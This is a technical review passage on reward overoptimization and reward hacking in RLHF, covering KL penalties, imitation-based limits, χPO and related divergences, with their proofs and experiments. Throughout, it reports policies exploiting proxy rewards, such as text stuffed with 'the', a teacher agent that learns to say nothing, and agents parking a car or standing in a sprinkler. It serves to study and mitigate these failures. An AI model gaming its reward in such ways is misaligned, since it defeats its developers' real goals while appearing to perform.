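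Bounding the reward works less well when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish the largest gains and losses from those at the clipping limits. Bounding also doesn't correct a proxy that moderately overrates bad responses or one trained on too little preference data.

The theorem also proves only that certain policies exist, and training still has to find them. A run that samples a million responses has about a 1% chance of producing at least one response whose probability is 1 in 100 million. A reader of the researchers' forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, added that a score high enough to change the policy would be easy to spot as an outlier. The researchers had written that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by its actions,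 and they changed "impossible" to "difficult". They still worry about future training methods that generalize to situations never sampled, or that people cannot inspect.

The objection is convincing for an isolated response but weaker when scores rise gradually toward the exploit. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy with PPO and added a heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β to hold KL near 0.5. The policy first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual, then text full of the word, with proxy rewards above a billion. It could learn the exploit in small steps because it could always find a slightly higher-scoring version. The researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

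The risk also depends on how a developer limits KL. If β is fixed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, the researchers think proxy reward and KL will probably both grow, which leaves open what happens to gold reward. They consider the low-KL failure more likely when a developer caps KL or adjusts β to reach a target KL, because the policy can then raise proxy reward further only by making its exploits more extreme or its ordinary responses worse.

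Independence is the least realistic premise, but only the favorable results and the threshold results rely on it. A small change to an example in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows what can happen without it. Suppose gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for most extreme responses, but normal with a standard deviation of 2 for responses with gold rewards between −1 and 1. Although the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of gold reward, nearly all the highest proxy scores belong to mediocre responses with large errors, so the average gold reward of the selected responses approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

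*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) finds that even light-tailed errors can produce the harmful, strong form of Goodhart's law when they depend on the goal. A developer who confirms that a reward model has light tails has therefore ruled out one cause of overoptimization, but not dependence between the errors and the goal, which is probably the most important cause today.

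If gold reward and error are both heavy-tailed, the theorems predict very little. The researchers wrote in reply to another reader that almost any combination of the two is then possible at low KL. They expect error to have the heavier tail in practice, but they base this judgment on how common Goodhart's law is, not on a measurement.

### Staying close to an imitator

The reference policy is only a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to the imitation and still do things those people never would.

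Suppose a trusted person never reveals a password, but a model trained to imitate that person would reveal it 1% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy that also reveals the password 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never does. Imitation training reduces only the person's divergence from the imitator, which is averaged over what the person does, so the small probabilities that the imitator gives to everything else barely affect it.

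Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be dangerous even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable explanation of the trusted people's behavior. It gives an explanation that is n bits long a starting weight of 2^(-n), so simpler explanations count for more, and then updates the weights on the evidence.

Suppose something happens for the first time. One possible explanation of the people's behavior is that they behave normally until this event and then do whatever maximizes the reward. This fits all past behavior as well as the explanation that they always behave normally. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, this explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the normal one. A policy can therefore switch to maximizing the reward with a total KL divergence of about 20 × log 2 ≈ 14 nats, and this total doesn't grow however long the policy continues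 afterward.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so describing the simplest one takes more bits. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the KL limit that would keep the policy safe also rises extremely slowly.

To look for the same pattern in a real model, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and was also the reference policy. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent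 from learning. They instead designed the policy so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its KL budget early to establish the pattern of silence, because Mixtral readily continued it once it had begun. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

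Lengthening the conversation without changing the total KL budget lowered the average KL per token but did not make the behavior more normal. Empty messages were about as frequent as in the shorter conversation with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A low KL per token is therefore weak evidence that behavior in a long conversation will be normal.

This failure can occur without heavy tails or independent errors. The reward for each reply was bounded, so PAR's remedy would not have prevented it. The agent must be able to find the exploit, however, and a tighter total budget would still have made it harder to reach.

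The step from the theorem to real systems is the weakest part of the argument. No language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to test the theorem directly. Their experiment supports the claim that a policy can push an imitator into simple behavior with little KL divergence. It does not support the claim that the best strategies for earning reward are generally simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward.

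*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also did not measure the agent's divergence from real people. It argues that fewer than one in 22,000 (e^10) real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the 10-nat agent was probably more than 10 nats from human behavior. This is plausible for teachers, but Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, which may include transcripts with blank turns. In a forum discussion under the same title, a reader suggested also comparing high-level summaries of the conversations, where odd behavior with a low KL might stand out.

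Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL divergence but replacing the reference policy. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the trusted people's behavior assigns to it. If one of those explanations is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second.

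When the explanations disagree, the imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and the probability that the system asks a person for help is the amount missing. These requests become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version for a language model, so no experiment has tested the proposal.

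## Replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence in preference training

A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so it barely discourages a policy from making a very rare response common. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself, so it penalizes that change more heavily. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used this divergence to design χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), a direct preference method that differs from DPO by one line of code. They proved that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses are well represented in the preference data, a guarantee that DPO lacks.

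### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

Let z be the density ratio of a response, π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ × the average of (z − 1)², over responses y drawn from π_ref.

The chi-squared divergence equals ½(C − 1), where C, the coverage coefficient, is the average density ratio over the trained policy's own responses. A policy identical to the reference policy has C = 1. A policy that always gives the same response has C = 1/p, where p is the reference probability of that response, so C = 100 if p is 1%. A low C means good coverage, because data drawn from the reference policy then contain many of the responses that the trained policy would give.

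The two divergences are similar for small changes but differ greatly when density ratios are large. If training moves the probabilities of two responses from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the density ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. C is then 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64, so the chi-squared divergence is 0.32, and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. In the earlier calculation with a rare response, the KL divergence is only 0.128 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000.

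### How coverage limits the reward model's error

Suppose a reward model learned from comparisons of the reference policy's responses, and its root-mean-square error on such responses is ε. To find its average error on another policy's responses, multiply the error on each reference response by the density ratio z and average over the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square values. The average of z² over the reference policy is C, so

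average error on π's responses ≤ ε√C = ε√(1 + 2χ²).

Huang and colleagues apply this argument to differences between scores, because Bradley–Terry data do not determine the scores themselves. Ignoring constant factors, they write the limit as ε√(1 + χ²).

If ε is 0.1 points, the average error is at most 0.13 points for the policy with C = 1.64 and 1 point for a policy with C = 100. KL divergence gives no comparable limit, because a policy can exploit a large error on a very rare response while increasing KL very little.

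A chi-squared penalty is therefore a form of pessimism. It lowers a policy's estimated reward when the policy relies on responses that the data represent poorly. For each sampled response, a KL penalty subtracts β log z from the reward, while a chi-squared penalty subtracts β(z − 1)/2. If a response has become 1,000 times as probable (z = 1,000), the KL penalty is about 6.9β and the chi-squared penalty is about 500β.

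### From DPO to χPO

DPO's derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty. The same approach works for other divergences. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the penalized objective, so the reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same for every response. Apart from constants, the marginal penalty is β log z for KL and βz for chi-squared. Huang and colleagues use both divergences with the same weight, which gives

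r(y) = β(z + log z) + a constant.

As in DPO, the constant cancels, and the loss for one preference pair is

−log σ(β[φ(z_chosen) − φ(z_rejected)]), where φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO has the same loss with φ(z) = log z.

The method also clips the difference in implicit reward, β[φ(z_chosen) − φ(z_rejected)], to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the gold reward. Unlike in DPO, a pair has no further effect on training once its difference passes 2R.

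Huang and colleagues keep some KL because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, and A's reward is one point higher. Let z be a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With chi-squared alone, the best policy would need z_A − z_B = 1/β. But the two ratios add up to 2, so they cannot differ by more than 2, and B's probability is zero for any β below 0.5. A reward difference of five points would give the same policy, so the rewards cannot be recovered from the policy, as DPO's substitution requires.

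Adding log z solves this problem because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero, which keeps every probability above zero. Only a little KL is necessary, since the guarantee is essentially the same with φ(z) = z + γ log z for any γ in (0, 1].

### A cap on density ratios

The change from log z to z + log z sharply limits how much more probable any response can become. Because probabilities sum to one, at least one response must have a density ratio of 1 or less, and for that response φ(z) is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so no other response can have a φ(z) more than R/β higher. The largest ratio therefore satisfies

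z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β.

If this ratio is at least 1, log z is not negative, so z is at most 1 + R/β. For KL, the same argument gives log z ≤ R/β, so z is at most exp(R/β). With a reward range of 1, these limits are as follows.

| β | Largest ratio with χPO's penalty | Largest ratio with KL alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |
| 0.005 | 201 | about 10⁸⁷ |

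χPO can still make a bad response extremely unlikely. For ratios well below 1, log z dominates φ(z), so the smallest possible ratio is roughly exp(−R/β), as it is with KL.

The cap is strict for language models because it applies to whole responses. At β = 0.1, a 100-token response reaches the cap, a ratio of 11, if the policy makes each token only 2.4% more probable. The cap also limits the KL divergence to log 11, or 2.4 nats, whereas several of the RLHF policies described earlier moved 20 nats or more. A developer who wants a larger change has to use a much smaller β or a weaker divergence.

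### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares the policy that χPO learns, π̂, with any other policy, π*. Let J be a policy's average gold reward, C the coverage coefficient of π*, and n the number of preference pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n) + βC + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, V is an upper limit on differences in implicit reward, and ≲ means "at most, ignoring constant factors". With the best β for a given π*, the whole bound is proportional to √(C/n). Matching a policy with C = 4 to a given accuracy therefore takes about four times as many comparisons as matching one with C = 1.

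The comparison policy affects the bound only through its own coverage. If the data cover one good policy well, χPO should do nearly as well as that policy, even if other policies that training could produce are poorly covered. The reference policy has C = 1, so χPO should never do much worse than its starting point. Earlier analyses of DPO and PPO, which Huang and colleagues cite, give bounds that depend on the worst coverage of any policy that training could produce, so a single poorly covered policy can make them useless.

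The proof relies on the fact that χPO's policy is the best one for its own implicit reward under the combined penalty. Leaving out the KL part, which changes only the constants, let Ĵ be a policy's average implicit reward and Ĉ the coverage coefficient of π̂. Measure both J and Ĵ relative to the reference policy. Three inequalities then hold:

- J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε√C, by the limit on reward error.
- Ĵ(π*) − (β/2)C ≤ Ĵ(π̂) − (β/2)Ĉ, because π̂ maximizes the penalized objective.
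- Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + ε√Ĉ, again by the limit on reward error.

Combining them gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C + (β/2)C + [ε√Ĉ − (β/2)Ĉ].

The part in brackets depends on the learned policy, whose coverage could be very poor. But the penalty, (β/2)Ĉ, grows faster than the reward error, ε√Ĉ, so the error minus the penalty is at most ε²/(2β), however large Ĉ is. A KL penalty could not offset the error in this way, because KL divergence is at most log Ĉ, which grows more slowly than √Ĉ.

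Huang and colleagues call (β/2)C the bias and ε²/(2β) the overoptimization error. The bias grows with β because the penalty also discourages training from reaching π*. When the penalty is too weak to offset the reward model's mistakes, the result is overoptimization error, which shrinks as β grows. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the total bound has its minimum of 0.40 at β = 0.05. It rises to 0.72 at β = 0.01, mostly from overoptimization error, and to 1.21 at β = 0.5, mostly from bias.

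### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with a prompt that has four possible responses. A safe response has a gold reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%. A common bad response has a gold reward of 0. Two rare responses, one good (gold reward 1) and one bad (gold reward 0), each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), which is 0.5% for n = 100 comparisons.

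Training selects one of two reward models. Both score the safe response and the common bad one correctly, but the wrong model swaps the scores of the two rare responses. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. In that case, both models fit the data equally well, and training may select the wrong one. The table shows the result for β = 0.1.

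| | Safe | Rare good | Rare bad | Common bad | Gold reward | Shortfall against always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.490 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| DPO | 0.401 | 0.00003 | 0.596 | 0.003 | 0.201 | 0.299 |
| χPO | 0.934 | 0.0004 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.467 | 0.033 |

DPO makes the rare bad response 119 times as probable as before and ends up worse than the reference policy. χPO, using the same wrong reward model, makes it only 5.7 times as probable. Most of the remaining probability goes to the safe response, which the reward model scores correctly and which appears often in the data. Neither method can find the rare good response, because nothing in the data identifies it.

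DPO also lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the comparisons. The safe response falls from 50% to 40%, even though people usually prefer it to the common bad one. Researchers have observed the same pattern in real DPO training. The example shows that it can occur when a reward model extrapolates from the responses in the data to ones outside it.

χPO's advantage is smaller if a developer can choose β separately for each method. At β = 0.22, DPO's shortfall in this example drops to about 0.08. χPO's lowest shortfall is about 0.02, at β = 0.07. A larger β therefore removes much of DPO's overoptimization here, but also makes it learn less from the data.

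### Two prompts that need different penalty weights

In a second example, DPO cannot avoid that drawback. The example has two equally likely prompts, one of which is the four-response prompt just described, where DPO needs a large β. On the other prompt, the safe response is only slightly better than the rest (by 0.075 points when n = 100), so the policy needs a small β to learn to prefer it. At β = 0.109, which is 1/(2 log n), DPO raises the safe response's probability on this prompt only from 50% to 67%.

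Huang and colleagues prove that, for every β, DPO has at least a 6% chance of falling short of the safe policy by a minimum amount that depends on β. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), that minimum is 1/16 of a point, however large the dataset. If β is larger, the minimum is log 2/(16 log n), which shrinks very slowly with more data. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 only halves it, from 0.009 to 0.005. χPO's bound is proportional to 1/√n, so the same increase reduces it by a factor of ten.

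The result also applies to DPO with a supervised loss on the reference policy's responses, a common remedy for falling probabilities. Earlier work proved a coverage guarantee for this combination, but only for convex sets of reward models, in which any blend of two models in the set is also in the set. Neural networks with a fixed architecture do not satisfy this condition. In the example, the supervised loss does not help because the policies for the right and wrong reward models give the reference responses the same average log probability.

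These examples are worst cases. They assume that there are only two candidate reward models and that training produces the wrong one whenever both fit the data equally well. They prove that a KL penalty can fail where χPO succeeds, but they don't establish how often this happens with real language models.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task. The reference policy was a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the training data had 92,900 preference pairs. GPT-4o judged each final policy's summaries of 512 posts against those in the dataset. The table gives the average win rate and standard error over three random seeds.

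| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO was far less sensitive to a small β. At β = 0.005, DPO collapsed, while χPO won slightly more than half its comparisons even after four epochs. At β = 0.05, χPO lost much less than DPO during the second epoch. But it did not prevent overoptimization altogether, since its win rate fell from 56.5% after one epoch to 48.0% after four.

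The experiment gives little evidence that χPO produces a better policy than well-tuned DPO. In the standard setup (β = 0.05, one epoch), the difference was 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error. In a longer run, DPO's win rate peaked at about half an epoch, so stopping there would have avoided the later decline. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty, which a developer could imitate by raising DPO's β. Huang and colleagues plotted KL divergence and win rate during training but did not compare the methods' win rates at equal KL, so it is not clear whether χPO raises the gold–KL frontier.

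χPO also received more tuning. Huang and colleagues found that large density ratios could make training unstable, so they replaced φ(z) with

z^α + γ log z,

and searched over α = ¼ or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1 for each β. The two methods otherwise shared the same settings, such as the learning rate. Only α = 1 corresponds to the chi-squared divergence. With α = ¼, the penalty is weaker than chi-squared but still stronger than KL for very large ratios. For a ratio of 10,000, z^¼ is 10, only slightly more than log z, which is 9.2. For a ratio of 100 million, z^¼ is 100, while log z is 18.4.

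Based on the published settings, five of the six χPO results in the table, including all three at β = 0.005, appear to have used α = ¼. The most striking results therefore support a penalty that grows as a power of the density ratio, but they do not test the chi-squared divergence itself. Huang and colleagues state that their proof method also works for these weaker divergences, with slower improvement as the dataset grows, but they do not write out the proof.

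### Chi-squared in RLHF

The same penalty can replace KL in RLHF with a separate reward model. In this version, which Huang and colleagues call χ²-RLHF, an algorithm such as PPO maximizes the average of

r(y) − β π(y)/[π_ref(y) + ηπ(y)].

The small constant η keeps the fraction below 1/η. Without it, a few responses with very large density ratios could dominate the estimated penalty. The guarantee for χ²-RLHF has the same form as the one for χPO but does not depend on V. The χ²-RLHF guarantee also separates the error in the reward model, which depends on the number of human comparisons, from the error in training the policy, which a developer can reduce with more unlabeled prompts.

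This method is the more direct alternative to the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested in 2022. But Huang and colleagues ran experiments only with χPO, so they have not shown that a chi-squared penalty would increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence in PPO training.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the set of possible policies includes the best policy under the combined penalty. A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly. The guarantee also requires training to find the policy with the lowest loss, which is not certain for a large network.

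The bound grows exponentially with the reward range, R. It contains a factor of e^(2R), which is 7.4 for a range of 1, about 22,000 for 5, and 485 million for 10. Comparisons provide little information about large differences in reward, because people choose the better response almost every time whether the difference is 6 points or 10. Huang and colleagues consider exponential growth unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model, and other methods have the same problem. For realistic numbers of comparisons, the bound shows how the shortfall changes with coverage and data, but it does not predict a policy's quality.

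Choosing β is also difficult. The best value depends on the coverage of the policy that the developer hopes to match, and computing it would require the gold reward. Huang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to choose this value from data. A developer can instead make β proportional to 1/√n, but the bound then grows with C rather than √C, which makes it about ten times as large for a policy with C = 100. χPO therefore still needs tuning and some measure of quality, though in the summarization experiment it tolerated a poor choice of β much better than DPO did.

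Another restriction is that the responses in the preference data must come from the reference policy. Otherwise the density ratio does not measure how well the data represent a response. Many public datasets do not meet this condition. The summarization experiment did not meet it either, because people and other models wrote the summaries in its preference pairs.

If preferences do not follow a single reward, no method can have the same kind of guarantee. People might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no response is best. A common goal is then the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Suppose instead that A and B are equally good, and the data contain many comparisons between them but none involving C. The right choice is B if C beats A and loses to B, but A if C beats B and loses to A. More comparisons of A and B cannot distinguish these cases.

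Huang and colleagues prove the general result by constructing two problems in which a minimax winner has good coverage (a density ratio of at most 2). Every algorithm fails by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however much data it has. They also give an iterative version of χPO for such preferences. It learns a model of which response people would choose, then repeatedly updates the policy to do better against its own current version. Its guarantee is more demanding because, for every policy, the data must cover some competing policy that does nearly as well against it as any other.

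### Later tests and extensions

The most detailed independent test is in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on the requirement that the data come from the reference policy. To show why this matters, they use a prompt with three responses, the best of which appears 93% of the time in the preference data. χPO does better than DPO when the reference policy has the same probabilities as the data, but it fails when the reference policy gives the best response a probability of only 0.025%.

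The cap on density ratios explains this failure. The average rewards differ by 0.5 and β is 0.001, so even with perfectly accurate rewards, χPO could make the best response at most 501 times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Its probability would rise from 0.025% to about 12.5%. The penalty restricts this response as if its quality were uncertain because the reference policy rarely produces it, although the data contain plenty of evidence that it is good.

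Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, which uses disagreement between policies to measure uncertainty. It splits the preference data into two to four parts and trains a policy on each with a version of DPO. When generating text, it assigns each possible next token the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one, so a token that only one policy favors stays unlikely. The method does not require information about where the responses in the data came from.

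The models were trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Llama-3-70B judged each trained model's answers to 805 prompts against its starting model's answers. The table gives the win rate at each method's best epoch.

| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a supervised loss | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |

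χPO did much better than the supervised loss with Mistral and about equally well with Llama, even though its guarantee did not apply to this data. PEPO came first with both models. Each result comes from a single random seed, and Barla and colleagues tried several ensemble sizes for PEPO but only one setting for χPO, so PEPO's lead may be partly due to tuning. Since every method was stopped at its best epoch, the table compares peak quality, which the experiment by Huang and colleagues did not. It leaves out plain DPO, however, so it does not show whether χPO has a higher peak than the method it modifies.

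In the same experiments, it was hard to tell when to stop training early. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped for every model tested. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs was not the best one, and higher held-out loss often went with a higher win rate. Missing the peak would matter less with a method whose quality levels off.

PEPO is not the only rival to χPO. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that IS-DPO, described earlier, also outperforms other methods designed to limit overoptimization.

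Other researchers have extended the theory. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts the method to corrupted preference labels and to labels protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals' choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds a chi-squared penalty to a version of DPO that also uses ratings, and proves a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single policy. It also notes that chi-squared and KL remain close when the policy cannot move far from its reference.

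PEPO has the same kind of guarantee but does not require the data to come from the reference policy or β to match an unknown coverage coefficient. However, its proof treats every prompt and response separately, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. χPO's proof allows policies that generalize between responses but requires data from the reference policy. Barla and colleagues call combining these advantages in one method the most important open problem raised by their work.

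## Other divergences and penalties proposed in place of KL

The chi-squared divergence also appears in a more general theory that applies to any proxy reward, whether learned or hand-written. Other proposals use different divergences, add a second loss to DPO, or correct the reward itself.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the real goal in ordinary behavior. In normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But in a traffic simulation, a policy trained to maximize average speed parked a car on a highway on-ramp. Highway traffic sped up, and the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived.

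*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. A proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the gold reward over the reference policy's behavior, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower gold reward than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the gold reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking in this sense is narrower than overoptimization. If a policy's gold reward rises from the reference policy's 0 to 1.0 and then drops to 0.4, the policy has overoptimized but has not hacked the reward.

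A learned reward model satisfies the definition if it is accurate on the reference policy's responses. If its mean squared error on those responses is at most 10% of the gold reward's variance, its correlation with the gold reward is at least 0.9.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the gold reward. Let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and G its gain in gold reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

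G ≥ [P − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))]/r,

where C is the coverage coefficient, so C − 1 is twice the chi-squared divergence.

To prove this, let e be the standardized proxy reward minus r times the standardized gold reward. Under the reference policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under any other policy is at most √((1 − r²)(C − 1)). That mean is P − rG, and rearranging gives the bound.

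With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.8, a policy with C = 1.64 must have gained at least 0.4 standard deviations of gold reward. With C = 5, the bound is −0.5, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy.

The bound is too weak to be useful for most RLHF policies. KL divergence is at most log C, so a policy with a KL divergence of 20 nats has a C of at least 485 million. Even with a correlation r of 0.99, its proxy reward would have to rise by about 3,100 standard deviations before the bound became positive. If proxy rewards are normally distributed and the policy follows the exponential formula, the bound turns negative at about 0.9 nats for r = 0.8 and 2.8 nats for r = 0.99. The theorem therefore supports a chi-squared penalty for small changes to a policy, but it provides little information about the much larger changes in most experiments on overoptimization.

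Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that it can be impossible to raise the bound above zero, even when a better policy exists. In that case, maximizing the bound prevents reward hacking but may not improve the policy.

### Why compare the states a policy visits

A KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of the policy's actions. For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in these probabilities can lead to very different situations. Suppose an agent leaves a safe state with a probability of 1% at each step, and training raises this to 2%. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step, but the chance of leaving within 100 steps rises from 63% to 87%.

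Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, giving less weight to later steps. They prove that no penalty on average differences in action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs. For any f-divergence (a family that includes KL and chi-squared) and any way of scaling it, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the gold reward.

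The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. It matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Visit frequencies are harder to compute than action probabilities, so the researchers train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies. PPO then trains the policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on that estimate.

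### Results in five environments

The traffic simulation was one of five test environments. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political consequences. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can earn more proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The fifth environment was a language-model experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model.

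The table gives the median gold reward over five random seeds, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher numbers are better, so negative numbers are better when they are closer to zero. "Visits" means comparing both states and actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
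| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Whether a penalty compared visits or actions often mattered more than which divergence it used. In the diabetes simulation, both penalties on actions left the policy slightly worse than the reference policy, while both penalties on visits improved it by about a third. Chi-squared had a large advantage over KL only in the tomato world. In the pandemic simulation, KL did better than chi-squared when the researchers compared states alone (−10.24 against −10.68).

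In the language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty achieved slightly higher gold reward than KL and was much less sensitive to its weight. It beat the reference policy at every tested weight from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. The five chi-squared policies were also more consistent, winning 52% to 54% of comparisons with the starting policy when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The KL policies won 12% to 54%, because one of them had hacked the reward.

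The way the researchers coded the penalties weakens this comparison. They added both penalties to the training loss. For KL they used k3, which in that position acts as the weaker penalty KL(π_ref‖π). For chi-squared they used z + 1/z − 2, where z is the density ratio. Differentiating this formula on responses from the current policy gives the gradient of the chi-squared divergence plus that of KL(π_ref‖π). The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding chi-squared to a weak penalty, and did not compare chi-squared with the usual KL penalty or with an unpenalized policy stopped early.

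The theory sets the penalty weight from r, which a developer can calculate only by measuring gold reward on some of the reference policy's behavior. In the experiments, the researchers instead tried several weights and reported the one with the highest gold reward.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the bound exact. They consider every gold reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy for the worst one. In the units used above, the worst possible gain is

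G = rP − √(1 − r²) × √(C − 1 − P²).

The first term is the part of the gold reward that the proxy predicts. The second is the most that the unpredictable part could subtract. The second term includes P² because some of the policy's movement went toward raising the proxy, and that movement cannot also lower the part unrelated to the proxy. With r = 0.8 and P = 0.8, the guaranteed gain at C = 1.64 is 0.64, compared with 0.40 under the earlier bound.

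Both bounds equal zero when P² = (1 − r²)(C − 1), so they guarantee improvement for exactly the same policies. The new formula gives training a more accurate objective but does not extend the guarantee to policies further from the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues also found that the original method updated the discriminator too few times per round, so the estimated ratios were inaccurate and policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case results. A chi-squared penalty on visits therefore depends on estimating large ratios accurately, which is hardest for the rare states where the penalty matters most.

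In the same five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the original, which is unsurprising because the new method maximizes worst-case return. It also remained competitive in gold reward.

The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They trained policies at several values and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.4 for the language model and 0.9 for diabetes. This avoids using gold reward, but the worst case depends on the assumed r.

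### Other f-divergences

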